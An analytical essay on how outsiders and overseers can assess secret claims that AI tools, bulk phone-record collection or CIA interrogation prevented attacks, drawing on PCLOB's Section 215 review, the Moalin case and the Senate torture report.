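# Evaluating secret claims that AI-enabled intelligence prevents attacks

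## The claims, and who is allowed to check them

In May 2026, FBI director Kash Patel said on Sean Hannity's podcast that artificial intelligence had helped stop several attacks, including school shootings. According to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel credits AI with stopping attacks* (2026), he said of the technology, "I'm using it everywhere."

An effectiveness claim asserts that a programme or tool helped to prevent attacks, or produced results that served that end. Governments made such claims about the bulk collection of phone records, the interception of foreigners' messages and the interrogation of prisoners long before they made them about AI. The person making the claim usually has the evidence, but secrecy rules usually forbid publishing it. The public therefore cannot check the claim and has to rely on an overseer, a person or body outside the programme's chain of command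 whose job is to check it. How much weight the claim deserves depends a good deal on which overseer checked it and what they examined.

### What the AI does

AI-enabled intelligence is intelligence work in which machine-learning systems (programs that learn patterns from examples) sort, search, translate, link, summarise or score information for analysts. Much of this is clerical work on more material than any human staff could handle.

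Tip sorting is the clearest case. The FBI receives thousands of tips a week, and Patel said that he had put AI into the centre that handles them. A typical sorting model reads each tip, estimates how urgent it is and moves the urgent ones up the queue, where an employee opens them. The main benefit is speed, but a real threat that the model scores low waits longer than it would in a queue ordered by time of arrival.

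Record linking estimates the probability that two records describe the same person and joins them if the probability is high enough. This helps when one man appears in several databases under three spellings of his name, two phone numbers and an old address. Fingerprint search, which Patel also mentioned, is similar. Machine translation lets an analyst who does not read a language decide whether a message should go to a linguist. Anomaly detection flags payments, journeys or calls that differ from the ordinary pattern. Most of those it flags turn out to be harmless.

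Large language models, which learn to interpret and produce language from huge amounts of text, do the summarising. According to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, an essay arguing for tighter limits on the technology, such a model can summarise thousands of documents together and interpret slang and allusions that earlier tools could not. It also searches by meaning, while older tools matched words. If an analyst asks who is organising a protest, the model can find a person whose own messages never contain the word "protest".

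In all of these tasks, the machine produces an intermediate result, such as a ranking, a candidate match, a rough translation or a draft. Somebody then has to act on it, generally using other information as well. A claim that AI stopped an attack therefore depends on the AI's part of the work having made a difference to the rest, whereas a claim about a whole surveillance programme does not.

### Why agencies keep the results secret

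There are often good reasons for secrecy. If an official reveals that a plot was discovered through a message between two particular men, their associates learn that one of the phones was compromised or that one of the men was an informer, which puts the source at risk. If the official reveals that the message was sent over a certain app, people who use the app for similar purposes will move elsewhere, and the agency will lose a method of gathering intelligence.

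With AI, the capability itself becomes a third thing to protect. Someone who knows what a tip-scoring model treats as urgent can word a threat so that it scores low, and someone who knows how often the model misses real threats knows the odds that it will miss his. The miss rate is therefore among the figures that an agency has the best reason to withhold, but it is also about the most useful figure an outside evaluator could have.

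Secrecy covers failures as well as successes, though, and the agencies under review help decide what stays secret. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, or the Board) is a US agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Its staff explain in a prefatory note, reproduced in beSpacific's *Use Of Open Source Information by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025), that the relevant agencies review every oversight report before publication to check its accuracy and determine what can be made public. The Board has some room to negotiate. For this report, the FBI agreed at the Board's request to release significant portions of its internal policies.

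### The overseers

The Board has the broadest remit of the American overseers. It grew out of the 9/11 Commission, which wanted a body inside the executive branch to watch over the government's new powers (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). It has five seats with six-year terms, and its members can examine classified material from across the government. The Board analyses what the executive branch does and advises the President and Congress (D.C. Circuit, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025), but it cannot order anyone to stop doing anything.

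Inspectors general work inside a single department or agency and report to both its head and Congress. They have more access there than any other overseer, with a legal right to see records and the power to question staff. The Justice Department's inspector general covers the FBI, and so would be the natural person to test Patel's claim. However, the heads of a few agencies, including the CIA and the Defense Department, can halt an inquiry on national-security grounds if they tell Congress.

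The intelligence committees of the House and Senate control budgets and write the laws, and the executive branch must by law keep them informed. In practice, most of what they learn comes from agency briefings, which a small number of cleared staff try to follow up. The committees also rely on the other overseers. When two dismissed members of the Board sued to get their seats back, they argued in their complaint that the dismissals would "starve Congress of the information it needs to legislate", and a group of members of Congress (2025) filed a brief supporting them.

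Courts review only part of the government's foreign surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviews surveillance under Section 702, the law allowing warrantless collection of foreigners' communications abroad. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under earlier approvals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court approves the procedures but has no part in deciding whom the National Security Agency (NSA) targets. Just Security points out that no court supervises the even larger body of collection under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order governing intelligence work overseas. The judges now hear from more people. PCLOB staff list among recent reforms a requirement that outside advisers (amici curiae) take part in every annual Section 702 certification, and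 a limited right for members of Congress to attend.

Apart from those few advisers, outside experts work from what is public: official statements, declassified opinions, transparency reports, criminal trials and the occasional leak.

### Four degrees of access

It is more useful to ask what a reviewer saw on a given occasion than what legal powers the reviewer had, because those powers are only a rough guide to what was seen. People often say they are judging a secret programme "without access to the details", a phrase that can cover four quite different situations.

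A reviewer with **full records** can open any file, read the logs, question the staff and, most importantly, choose what to look at. She can count the cases in which the tool failed as well as those in which it worked. She generally isn't allowed to publish the details, so her readers get only her conclusion and a trimmed version of her reasons.

The value of **selected case files** as evidence depends on who selected them. Suppose a tool produced 1,000 leads, of which ten led to a real plot. An agency that hands over only those ten files may describe each one accurately, but a reviewer who reads nothing else will see a tool that never errs. A reviewer who draws 100 of the 1,000 at random will find one success on average. Both can truthfully report that they studied the case files, but the first hasn't seen the other 990 and may not know how many there are.

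Selecting cases does less harm when the aim is to find faults, because a fault found in a selected case is real however the case was chosen. *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), by the GAO, Congress's audit office, drew on selected recommendations from the National Security Reviews, which look at compliance in the FBI's field offices. It found that instances of non-compliance had features in common, and that the bureau did not share potentially useful lessons among field offices. The same selection would be poor evidence of how often anything works.

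A reviewer who receives **briefings only** hears the agency's account and can ask questions about it. She may learn a great deal, but she can't find out what the briefer left out. Bodies with much wider legal access sometimes rely heavily on this kind of evidence too. One example is the Board's study of XKEYSCORE, a tool NSA analysts use to search intercepted data. According to an account carried by the national-security blog emptywheel, the Board met NSA staff and took briefings between May 2015 and November 2016, reviewed guidance, training and compliance mechanisms, and returned in early 2019 for further briefings and demonstrations. It then produced a detailed report, which was classified.

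Nearly everybody else has **public statements only**. These still let a reader check whether and when an arrest took place, and whether the charging documents mention a tip or a tool. But the reader has none of the evidence for the claimed link between the tool and the arrest.

### Two layers of opacity

A reviewer with full records of an older programme could reconstruct what happened. With AI, full records may not be enough. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes the difficulty in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). A black box is a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are hidden. National-security agencies already resemble one, since official secrecy keeps much of what they do from the public and some of it from Congress and the courts. The AI systems they use form a second box inside the first, because even their operators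 often cannot explain why a system gave a particular answer.

Even an inspector general with every security clearance could be unable to inspect an AI model that an intelligence agency uses. According to Just Security, AI companies concede that there is currently no reliable way to look inside a model as it works and check that it is reasoning correctly. The companies also tend to treat their training data and their models' weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as trade secrets, and may refuse to share them even with the agency paying for the model.

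American intelligence standards require finished reports to cite their sources so that readers can check them. A language model writes from patterns across all its training data, and nobody can reliably trace a given sentence back to the material behind it. The model may also give different answers to the same question. Some systems reduce the problem by making the model retrieve documents from a fixed collection and cite them, but the government has not disclosed whether it uses this or a similar safeguard.

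AI search may also make the records themselves less complete. Under the existing rules, an analyst who wants a particular American's messages in the Section 702 data has to type in a name or an address, and the system logs it. A model that searches by meaning can find the same person in response to a general question, so no identifier is typed or logged. An inspector with full access to the query log would see nothing wrong. This is a prediction about how the tools could behave, and an agency could presumably guard against it by logging every question and every document the model retrieves. Still, access to "full records" is less useful than it sounds unless somebody has checked what the records now contain.

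An AI system whose workings are opaque can be tested by giving it cases with known answers and counting its mistakes. The tester needs the clearance to access the system and the technical skill to evaluate it, and few people have both. Outsiders also can't learn much from how others have done this. If the surveillance court has considered the use of AI on Section 702 data, its analysis remains classified.

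### The overseers' present condition

Early in 2025 the Trump administration fired inspectors general across the federal government (Hendrix 2025, *Watching the Watchers*). Some vacancies have since been filled. *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (Newhouse 2026) reported a group of confirmations in August 2026, several of them to lead agencies that the administration had shrunk or otherwise weakened. A new inspector general has the same legal right to the files as the old one, but it is harder for an outsider to judge whether he will use it to contradict the president who appointed him and can remove him.

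The Board is in worse shape, and its condition is easier to establish. It needs three members to act, and in January 2025 the White House removed all three Democrats: Travis LeBlanc, Sharon Bradford Franklin and the computer scientist Edward Felten. That left Beth Williams, a Republican appointee, who was still the only member on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page in late November 2026. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Hendrix interviewed, counted three earlier periods when the Board had fewer than three members. They lasted almost five years, eight months and five months, so the current one is already longer than all but the longest.

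Williams acknowledged in February 2025 that she could not officially open new projects alone, though she insisted that existing work would go on. LeBlanc thought that one member could speak only for herself, and that the Board would be unable to produce its usual review of Section 702 before the law came up for renewal in 2026. He was strictly right, because the report that appeared in April came from the staff, under a "Sub-Quorum Policy". It found Section 702 to be among the country's most valuable tools against foreign threats. The title of Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) shows how some observers saw the report, and Williams probably added to their doubts by publishing an op-ed urging Congress to renew the law. None of this makes the staff's conclusion wrong. The same staff also published a report finding that the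 FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigour and clarity and does little to steer resources, which suggests they are still willing to criticise the agencies.

The legality of the removals depends on what Congress meant by making the Board independent. The statute does not say that a president needs a reason to dismiss a member. On 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton nevertheless ruled for LeBlanc and Felten (Franklin had not sued), holding that the Board's design implied such protection. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes him as writing that members would otherwise be "beholden to the very authority" they are supposed to oversee. The Board's history lends this reading some support. Nojeim recalled that the original Board sat within the White House, which made 200 changes to its first report. One member resigned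 in protest, and Congress then removed the wording that members served at the president's pleasure.

On 1 July 2025 the D.C. Circuit stayed Walton's order. The judges reasoned that courts have read unwritten job protection into statutes only for bodies that decide cases, while the Board only analyses and advises, which weakened its members' claim to protection. The court later paused the appeal to await the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The Supreme Court ruled for the president in mid-2026. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* summarises the ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies.

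LeBlanc and Felten's appeal was still pending on 13 November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with them. Four days later Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, reported that a panel had considered removals at two little-known government boards, probably including this one. Even a victory would leave the Board understrength, with at most two members, LeBlanc and Williams. LeBlanc's term lasts until January 2028, but Felten's had expired, and his right to stay on ran out in January 2026 at the latest.

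## What counts as preventing an attack

Patel's statement that AI had helped stop several attacks could mean at least five different things, and some of them are very modest. Suppose that police arrest a man who was planning to bomb a railway station, and that an official later says a certain tool helped. From weakest to strongest, the official might mean any of these:

1. Investigators used the tool in the case. An analyst ran the man's name through it at some point, and perhaps got nothing of interest back.
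2. The tool confirmed known facts. It returned the phone number of an associate whom detectives had already been following for a week.
3. The tool gave investigators a new lead. It returned the name of an associate they had never heard of, and they went to look at him.
4. The tool found the plot. Nobody suspected anything until it drew attention to the man.
5. Without the tool, the attack would have happened.

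A log of searches is enough to prove that investigators used the tool. To tell whether the tool produced a new lead or confirmed an existing one, a reviewer also needs dates showing what was already in the case file when the result arrived. To show that the tool found the plot, she needs to see what led investigators to open the file. No file can settle whether the tool prevented an attack, because that depends on what would have happened without it. That claim requires an argument that nobody else would have discovered the plotter in time and that he would have succeeded, which is uncertain because many plotters are incompetent or lose their nerve.

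The order isn't completely strict. A tool can find a plot that would have come to nothing, and a tool that had no part in finding a plot could still supply the address where the bomb was. But stronger claims are usually rarer and harder to prove. Officials tend to use words such as "helped" and "contributed", which are true at every point on the scale, so a listener can easily mistake a weak claim for a strong one.

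### Fifty-four events

In June 2013, classified documents that NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked to the Guardian revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The intelligence agencies responded with a list of 54 counterterrorism events in which, according to PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), Section 215 or Section 702 had "contributed to a success story". Twelve involved the phone records, so the other 42 rested on Section 702, the separate law under which the NSA collects foreigners' messages.

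The agencies' phrase was loose. A tool can contribute to a case just by confirming something, and an "event" need not be an attack. One of the twelve events was a fundraising case, and in five others the phone records showed that a plot abroad had no connection to the United States.

The claim grew in public. On 19 June 2013 President Obama told an audience in Berlin that the government knew of at least 50 threats it had averted because of this information. In July Mike Rogers, who chaired the House intelligence committee, told the House that the two programmes had stopped terrorist attacks 54 times. Within two months of the first leak, a list of cases to which the programmes had contributed had become a count of attacks they had stopped, and this only required each speaker to choose a slightly stronger verb than the last.

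Counting the two programmes' cases together was just as misleading. That summer's debate was mostly about phone records, so anyone who heard the number 54 would have credited those records with 42 cases in which they played no part.

### What phone records could supply

Under the programme at issue in the twelve cases, the NSA collected nearly all the call records that certain American phone companies generated, and kept them for five years. Each record gave both phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not what anyone said.

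Analysts could search the phone records only by starting from an approved number, according to Medine (2014), *Statement of David Medine*, his testimony to the House Judiciary Committee as the Board's chairman. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion, which he could put into words, that the number was associated with terrorism. An analyst could then retrieve that number's contacts (the first "hop"), their contacts (the second), and the contacts of those contacts (the third). If each phone had 40 contacts, the third hop could reach 64,000 numbers. From 2012 the database also repeated these searches automatically for every approved number.

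The programme produced phone numbers, or connections between two numbers, which the NSA passed to the FBI as leads. The leads did not include names or show what anybody intended. The programme could hardly prevent an attack by itself, and its defenders did not claim that it could.

The FBI could also get phone records the older way, by asking a company for a particular number's records with a subpoena or a national security letter (a demand the bureau can issue without going to a judge). PCLOB identified three advantages of holding everything in bulk. A search took moments, while a request could take days or longer. The records went back five years, while regulations required the companies to keep theirs for only eighteen months. And the extra hops could expose an indirect link. If suspect A calls an unknown, seemingly ordinary person B, investigators may never ask for B's records, and so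 may never learn that B also calls C, in whom they are very interested. Any claim for bulk collection in particular, rather than for phone records in general, therefore had to rest on speed, history or breadth.

### How the Board tested the claim

The Board had only just filled all five of its seats. Its chairman took office a week before the first leak, and it had two permanent staff. It still had good access. It received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI, the CIA, the Justice Department and the office that coordinates American intelligence, watched a demonstration of the system, and read inspector-general reports and other classified papers. For each of the twelve cases, it then asked what the phone records had accomplished and whether investigators could have done about as well by requesting particular records. It showed the agencies its draft account of the facts so that they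 could correct errors, but did not share its conclusions.

The agencies had chosen the twelve cases. That would seriously weaken a Board finding in the programme's favour, but it matters much less for an unfavourable one. The agencies were defending a programme that Congress was considering ending, so they had a strong incentive to present their best cases. If none of the twelve was a foiled attack, there was probably none among the cases they left out.

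The Board also needed a standard, and Medine took his from the 9/11 Commission, which had said that the executive should carry the burden of showing that a power "actually materially enhances security". Because this programme touched almost every American, the Board's majority looked for unique value, meaning results that less intrusive methods could not have supplied, and weighed that value against the harm to privacy.

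It then sorted the cases by the kind of value they showed, using seven categories of its own.

| Kind of value | What the phone records would do | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Negative reporting | Show that a known suspect or plot abroad has no phone contact with the United States | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details | Say more about a suspect or plot that investigators already know | 7 |
| Triage | Help investigators rank leads quickly when an attack may be close | 4 |
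| Identifying an unknown suspect | Point to somebody new | 1 |
| Finding a known suspect in the United States | Reveal that he has arrived from abroad | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | Reveal a plan nobody knew about | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | Contribute directly to stopping it | 0 |

The categories overlap, and PCLOB did not claim they were scientifically precise. The column adds up to 17 for only 12 cases, so some cases appear more than once, and quoting 17 as the number of successes would double-count them.

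Judged by the scale of claims, the table is rather discouraging for the programme. The seven cases in the second row are confirmations, or close to it, and in nearly all of them the FBI had obtained the same information independently. Triage was, in the Board's view, much the same thing done faster, and the information did not help to disrupt an attack in any of the four triage cases. One case produced something like a new lead, but no plot was discovered through the records in any case. The Board concluded that it knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

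### Four cases in public

The Board could publish its account of four of the twelve cases because officials had discussed them publicly in testimony and court filings. The important fact in each is how much the FBI already knew when it received the phone records.

The best known was the plot to bomb the New York subway. On 6 and 7 September 2009 the NSA, which was watching an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, intercepted emails to him from an unknown person in the United States. The writer wanted advice on mixing an explosive and seemed to be in a hurry. The FBI used a national security letter to identify him as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and began watching his house around the clock. Zazi drove a rental car to New York, followed by the FBI, and arrived on 10 September. Police stopped him on the George Washington Bridge and told him it was a random drug search. Agents also showed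 his photograph to an imam, who then told Zazi over the phone what they had asked. Zazi flew home on 12 September, and later said that he and his associates had abandoned the plan because they knew the government was watching them.

Investigators used the phone records only after the emails had started the investigation. An early NSA report listed calls from Zazi's phone and later reports supplied more leads, but none identified his associates in New York or the apartments where agents found bomb components. The one concrete result was a previously unknown phone number for Adis Medunjanin, a conspirator the FBI already knew about. The FBI did not arrest him until January 2010, which suggests that getting his number quickly made little difference. So the phone records confirmed a suspicion and added a detail. It is hard to say what stopped the attack. Investigators found the plot through the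 emails, but in the Board's account the plotters gave up because investigators had accidentally tipped them off.

The second case, which the FBI called Operation Wi-Fi, concerned a plan to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. While monitoring the internet traffic of an extremist in Yemen, the NSA found a link to someone in Kansas City. The FBI identified him as Khalid Ouazzani and found that he was in touch with others who were at a very early stage of planning. The NSA searched the phone records for numbers connected with the group only after that. The search returned contacts that the FBI had found, or was finding, by other means.

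David Coleman Headley, a Chicago man who helped organise the 2008 attack in Mumbai, was plotting against a Danish newspaper when the authorities arrested him in October 2009. They had identified him and learned about his associates abroad without the phone records. The numbers the NSA passed on corroborated calls the FBI already knew of. PCLOB found much the same in three other cases that it did not name.

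The fourth public case was the strongest. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a number in Somalia that it associated with al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, and phone records showed an indirect link to a number in San Diego. The NSA told the FBI, which noticed that the San Diego number was already connected with several of its open investigations. The FBI opened a preliminary inquiry and found that the phone belonged to Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver it had investigated some years earlier until it dropped the case for lack of information. In February 2013 a jury convicted Moalin and three other men of sending money to al-Shabaab.

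In this case the phone records did give the FBI a lead. The Board called the NSA's report the catalyst for the investigation, but thought that agents might well have spotted the number anyway, since it linked several of their own inquiries. It also doubted that bulk collection was necessary, because the NSA had started from one specific foreign number. Nobody charged the four men with planning any particular attack. At trial, prosecutors argued that they had sent $10,900 to al-Shabaab. The case was the programme's best demonstrated result in seven years. It had some value, because money keeps groups like al-Shabaab going, but it was far from preventing a bombing.

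### What the judges found in Moalin's file

Sean Joyce, then the FBI's deputy director, had given Congress a more impressive account. In June 2013 he told the House intelligence committee that the NSA had supplied a San Diego phone number, and that without the tip the bureau "would not have been able to reopen that investigation". At another hearing he named Moalin.

That was how the defendants learned, months after their trial, that the phone records had played any part. They asked for a new trial, arguing that the collection was illegal and that the evidence against them came from it. The main evidence was a wiretap on Moalin's phone, so the courts had to determine how much the wiretap had depended on the phone records.

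The decisive ruling was *United States v. Moalin* (2020), in which three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read the government's classified wiretap applications and supporting material. They held that the bulk collection of phone records had broken the surveillance statute and might have violated the Constitution. But they upheld the convictions because the government had not needed the records to justify the wiretap. The judges wrote that if officials had given the public a different impression, that impression was "inconsistent with the contents of the classified record".

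People sometimes overstate the ruling by citing it as a finding that Joyce's testimony was false. The judges were deciding whether the wiretap evidence derived from the phone records, not whether the NSA's tip had led the FBI to take another look at Moalin. On that second question the Board, which had also seen classified material, broadly agreed with Joyce. The tip could have restarted the inquiry even if information from elsewhere justified the wiretap. Still, a member of Congress listening to Joyce would probably have supposed that the prosecution rested on the phone records, but the evidence the jury heard did not rest on them.

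The government's account of the Moalin case also changed with its interests. Officials trying to save the programme in Congress emphasised its contribution to the case. In court, where a finding that the programme was illegal could have led judges to exclude the wiretap evidence, government lawyers maintained that the phone records had been unnecessary. The judges checked the lawyers' claim against the file and found it accurate. Secret claims of success rarely get that kind of examination, and it happened here only because a criminal conviction depended on it.

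The defence never saw the file, because the trial judge refused to show the wiretap papers even to defence lawyers with security clearance. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, Missakian, Zugman and Coleman (2025) argued on behalf of three of the men that the Ninth Circuit's conclusion contradicts what Joyce told Congress, and that cleared counsel should have been allowed to test it. Their argument about the procedure has merit, whatever one thinks of the result. The defence and the public have to rely on the judges' account of what the record contains.

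### Two dissents

Two of the Board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought their colleagues had undervalued the programme. They dissented from the recommendation to end it, which Senator Chuck Grassley said had passed 3–2 on party lines, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2015). Both had worked in George W. Bush's Justice Department, and each explained her reasons in a separate statement printed with the Board's report.

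Brand objected to the test. She wrote that there is no easy way to calculate what such a programme is worth, and that its benefit "cannot be simply whether it has already been the key factor" in thwarting an unknown attack. The NSA destroyed almost all the data unread, but she thought the main benefit was having it at hand when it was needed, like an insurance policy. In a fast-moving plot, analysts could search several companies' records at once to find connections or avoid wasting time on futile leads.

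Her main evidence was the attacks of 11 September 2001. Early in 2000 the NSA was listening to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man named Khalid, but it did not have the number he was calling from. He was Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers, and he was calling from San Diego. Brand and the two officials she cited made claims of quite different strength about these calls. Brand wrote that the phone records "could have been instrumental" in preventing the attacks. Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, had testified that the data would have provided an "opportunity" to prevent them, and Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, had written that it "would likely have prevented 9/11".

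The majority gave two answers. The first was that the government had failed to use what it knew. By early 2000 the CIA knew of Mihdhar and knew that he had a visa to enter the United States, but it neither told the FBI nor put him on a watchlist, and in San Diego he lived with a long-standing FBI informant. The second was that the NSA already had the number of the safe house. If the calls looked suspicious, the government could have asked American phone companies who had been calling it. This seems right to me as far as it goes, though

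 a request of that kind depends on somebody thinking to make it. A bulk database that repeated its searches automatically, as the NSA's did from 2012, would have needed only one official to approve the Yemen number once. Against that, the agencies that overlooked Mihdhar's visa might have overlooked one more phone number too.

Cook accepted that the government had not yet shown that the programme, as it then stood, justified its risks to privacy. Her objection was different. She thought the majority treated preventing a specific attack as the most important measure of value, and possibly the only one, which she called "unduly narrow". She argued that a tool also has value if it helps investigators understand their adversaries, check intelligence from other sources, focus on the most likely threats, or gain some peace of mind.

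The majority had conceded much of this. PCLOB acknowledged that intelligence work is cumulative and that people can rarely identify one technique without which a plot would have succeeded. A tool could make the country materially safer without supplying the critical piece. Four of the seven categories in the table have nothing to do with discovering or disrupting plots or with catching suspects as they arrive, so Cook was a little unfair in suggesting that the majority cared about little else. The two sides disagreed largely about what followed from these points. The majority thought modest and replaceable help could not justify collecting nearly everybody's phone records.

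The concession also creates a problem for the programme's defenders. If the contributions of different tools are too entangled to expect any one tool to have foiled a plot by itself, officials cannot fairly credit one tool with foiling 54. An official can reasonably say that the programme adds to a larger picture, or that it stopped particular attacks, but arguing that its contribution is cumulative undermines most claims that it stopped particular attacks. Without limits, the cumulative argument could also be used to defend any tool that analysts use, because every search can be said to add something, even if it returns only what they already knew.

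### When the records showed no threat

The five cases of negative reporting are the best test of these positions, because none involved an impending attack on the United States. Suppose that a foreign government uncovers a bomb plot and finds the ringleader's phone. The FBI has to decide whether to look for accomplices in America. The NSA checks the number and finds no American contacts, so the FBI can assign its agents to other work.

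These cases could not have counted towards the Board's headline finding, which covered only investigations involving a threat to the United States. Cook was right that this kind of measure leaves out real benefits. Ruling out a threat frees agents for other work, and it may even protect privacy, since the FBI will have less reason to look into innocent people. The majority agreed that such reassurance had some value, particularly when time was short, but doubted that sometimes helping to provide it could justify the government's collection of all Americans' phone records.

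The value of the five results depends on what the FBI did differently because of them, and the Board gave no figure for the work they saved when it discussed them. It also depends on whether a slower method would have been enough. In negative reporting, the government knows the suspect's number from the start, so it could have asked the phone companies for calls to and from that number. The advantage of bulk collection in these cases was that it was faster and covered additional hops, while requests to the companies would normally have covered only direct contacts.

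An incomplete phone database can still reveal real contacts, but a search that finds nothing is only as reliable as the database's coverage. Neither side of the Board discussed this problem in connection with these cases. Senator Richard Blumenthal told the Senate Judiciary Committee in February 2014 that the NSA had perhaps been collecting only 30 per cent of calls. If that was right, and the gaps fell at random, a suspect who made a single call to the United States had about a 70 per cent chance of leaving no trace. Even complete phone records would have missed contact through other channels. Zazi wrote to the courier in Pakistan by email, so a search of the courier's phone records could have found nothing even while Zazi was on his way to bomb New York.

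Negative reporting therefore supports a claim that the tool was useful to some unknown degree, but not a claim that it prevented anything. Cook recommended that the agencies develop measures of each programme's worth relative to their other tools and reassess the programmes periodically. For negative reporting, a simple measure would be to record what investigators decided after each clean result and check later whether an American contact turned up after all.

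## Whether the same result would have come without the tool

The claim that a tool prevented an attack is a claim about what would have happened if nobody had used the tool and everything else, including the suspects, the investigators and the other sources, had stayed the same. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so a reviewer has to infer it from what the investigators already had or could have obtained by other means.

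### Indispensable, redundant or just faster

Suppose analysts search a database on Monday and find the address of a bomb factory. Police raid it on Wednesday and learn that the bombers meant to strike on Saturday. The tool was indispensable if no other available method would have produced the address in time. It was one of several ways to get the address in time if an informant inside the group was about to report it on Tuesday. It only saved time if nobody else was about to find the address but a detective could have got it by Thursday with a court order for the landlord's records.

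Whether the search was indispensable or only convenient depends on whether the court order would have come in time to stop the attack. It might have come too late if it took until Sunday, but not if the bombers were still months from being ready. An official who calls a tool essential to a case therefore needs to give the date when the alternative would have produced the same information and the date when it would have been too late.

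Reviewers often use the "but for" test, which lawyers also use. Under this test, a tool gets credit if the result would not have happened without it. The test fails when two independent sources each reveal the same plot in time. Suppose police have an intercepted email and an informant's report, and either one would have led them to the plotters. Neither source passes the test, yet the bomb would have gone off if police had had neither.

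Suppose each source has a 90 per cent chance of catching a given plot, and the chances are independent. Together they have a 99 per cent chance, and removing either one lowers the figure to 90. The test therefore credits each source with 9 points, or 18 in all, and leaves the other 81 unassigned. A reviewer who judged the sources one at a time could recommend closing both, each on the ground that the other was enough. A tool is also redundant only while its backup lasts, and informants die or change sides. But an official who says that a redundant tool stopped the attack would mislead listeners, who will take that to mean that the attack would otherwise have happened.

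### Building the timeline

In a single case, the best way to judge whether the tool made a difference is to start with what people knew and when. A reviewer first collects records that officials made at the time, such as cables, search logs, warrant applications and arrest reports. Later summaries for budget hearings are much weaker evidence, because their writers knew the outcome and were usually seeking funding.

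She then lists the facts that mattered, such as a name, an address or the plan itself. For each one she records when any part of the government first had it and from which source, and she treats later reports of the same fact as confirmations. She should also record when somebody acted on it, since a fact can sit unnoticed in a database for months.

For each fact that the government first learned through the tool, she asks what lawful alternative was available and how long it would have taken, based on the same step in similar investigations. An alternative that was already under way deserves more weight than one that investigators used routinely but had not yet tried, which in turn deserves more than one that nobody had thought of. Hindsight makes this last kind look much easier than it was. After an arrest, everybody knows whose records to request, but beforehand the investigators may have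 had several hundred names.

### The Senate's test of the CIA's claims

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) is probably the fullest application of this method to secret claims of success. Between 2002 and 2009 the CIA ran a programme of secret prisons that held at least 119 people. It subjected at least 39 of them to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, which included waterboarding, slamming prisoners against walls and keeping them awake for up to 180 hours. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, concluded that this was torture.

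The CIA defended the programme mainly by citing its results. Officials told the White House, Congress and the Justice Department that the techniques had thwarted specific plots and led to the capture of specific terrorists, and that the information was "otherwise unavailable". That last claim is counterfactual, and it mattered legally. In March 2005 a Justice Department lawyer asked the CIA for case studies, explaining that the legal standard required him to weigh the government's need for the information. In a memorandum that May, he relied on the CIA's answers in finding the techniques lawful.

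Nobody had properly checked those answers. The CIA's inspector general, two senior CIA officers and a panel of two outsiders had each reviewed the programme by 2005, but all of them relied on interviews with its staff and documents written by those staff. The committee found no sign that any of them had tried to confirm whether the intelligence came from a prisoner after the techniques began, or whether the government already had it. When White House officials asked for more evidence in 2004, the CIA replied that such a review was "difficult, if not impossible".

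To check the CIA's claims, a small group of the committee's staff reviewed more than six million pages of original cables, intelligence reports, emails and interview transcripts between 2009 and 2012. They took 20 documents in which the CIA had described the programme's successes and counted how often each success appeared. Eight appeared most often. The plot to attack Heathrow Airport and Canary Wharf was in all 20 documents, and six of the others were in 17 or 18. The staff added twelve more successes and compared all 20 examples with the dated records.

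The committee found all 20 claims wrong in fundamental respects. In some cases the success was unrelated to anything a prisoner said during or after the techniques. In the rest, the information either confirmed what the government already knew or came from the prisoner before the techniques began. As with the twelve phone-records cases, the agency had mostly chosen the examples itself, which makes the unfavourable result stronger evidence.

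The agency had also pointed to the volume of intelligence. Michael Hayden, then its director, told the committee in 2007 that all 97 prisoners had contributed to some 8,000 reports. The committee counted 5,874 reports based on a single prisoner. About a third of the 119 prisoners had produced none, while 25 prisoners had produced 89 per cent. The CIA had never used the techniques on two of the five most productive. Some reports were misleading. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed (KSM), who planned the 11 September attacks, said under threat of more waterboarding that he had sent a man to Montana to recruit African-American converts to Islam, but later admitted that he had made it up.

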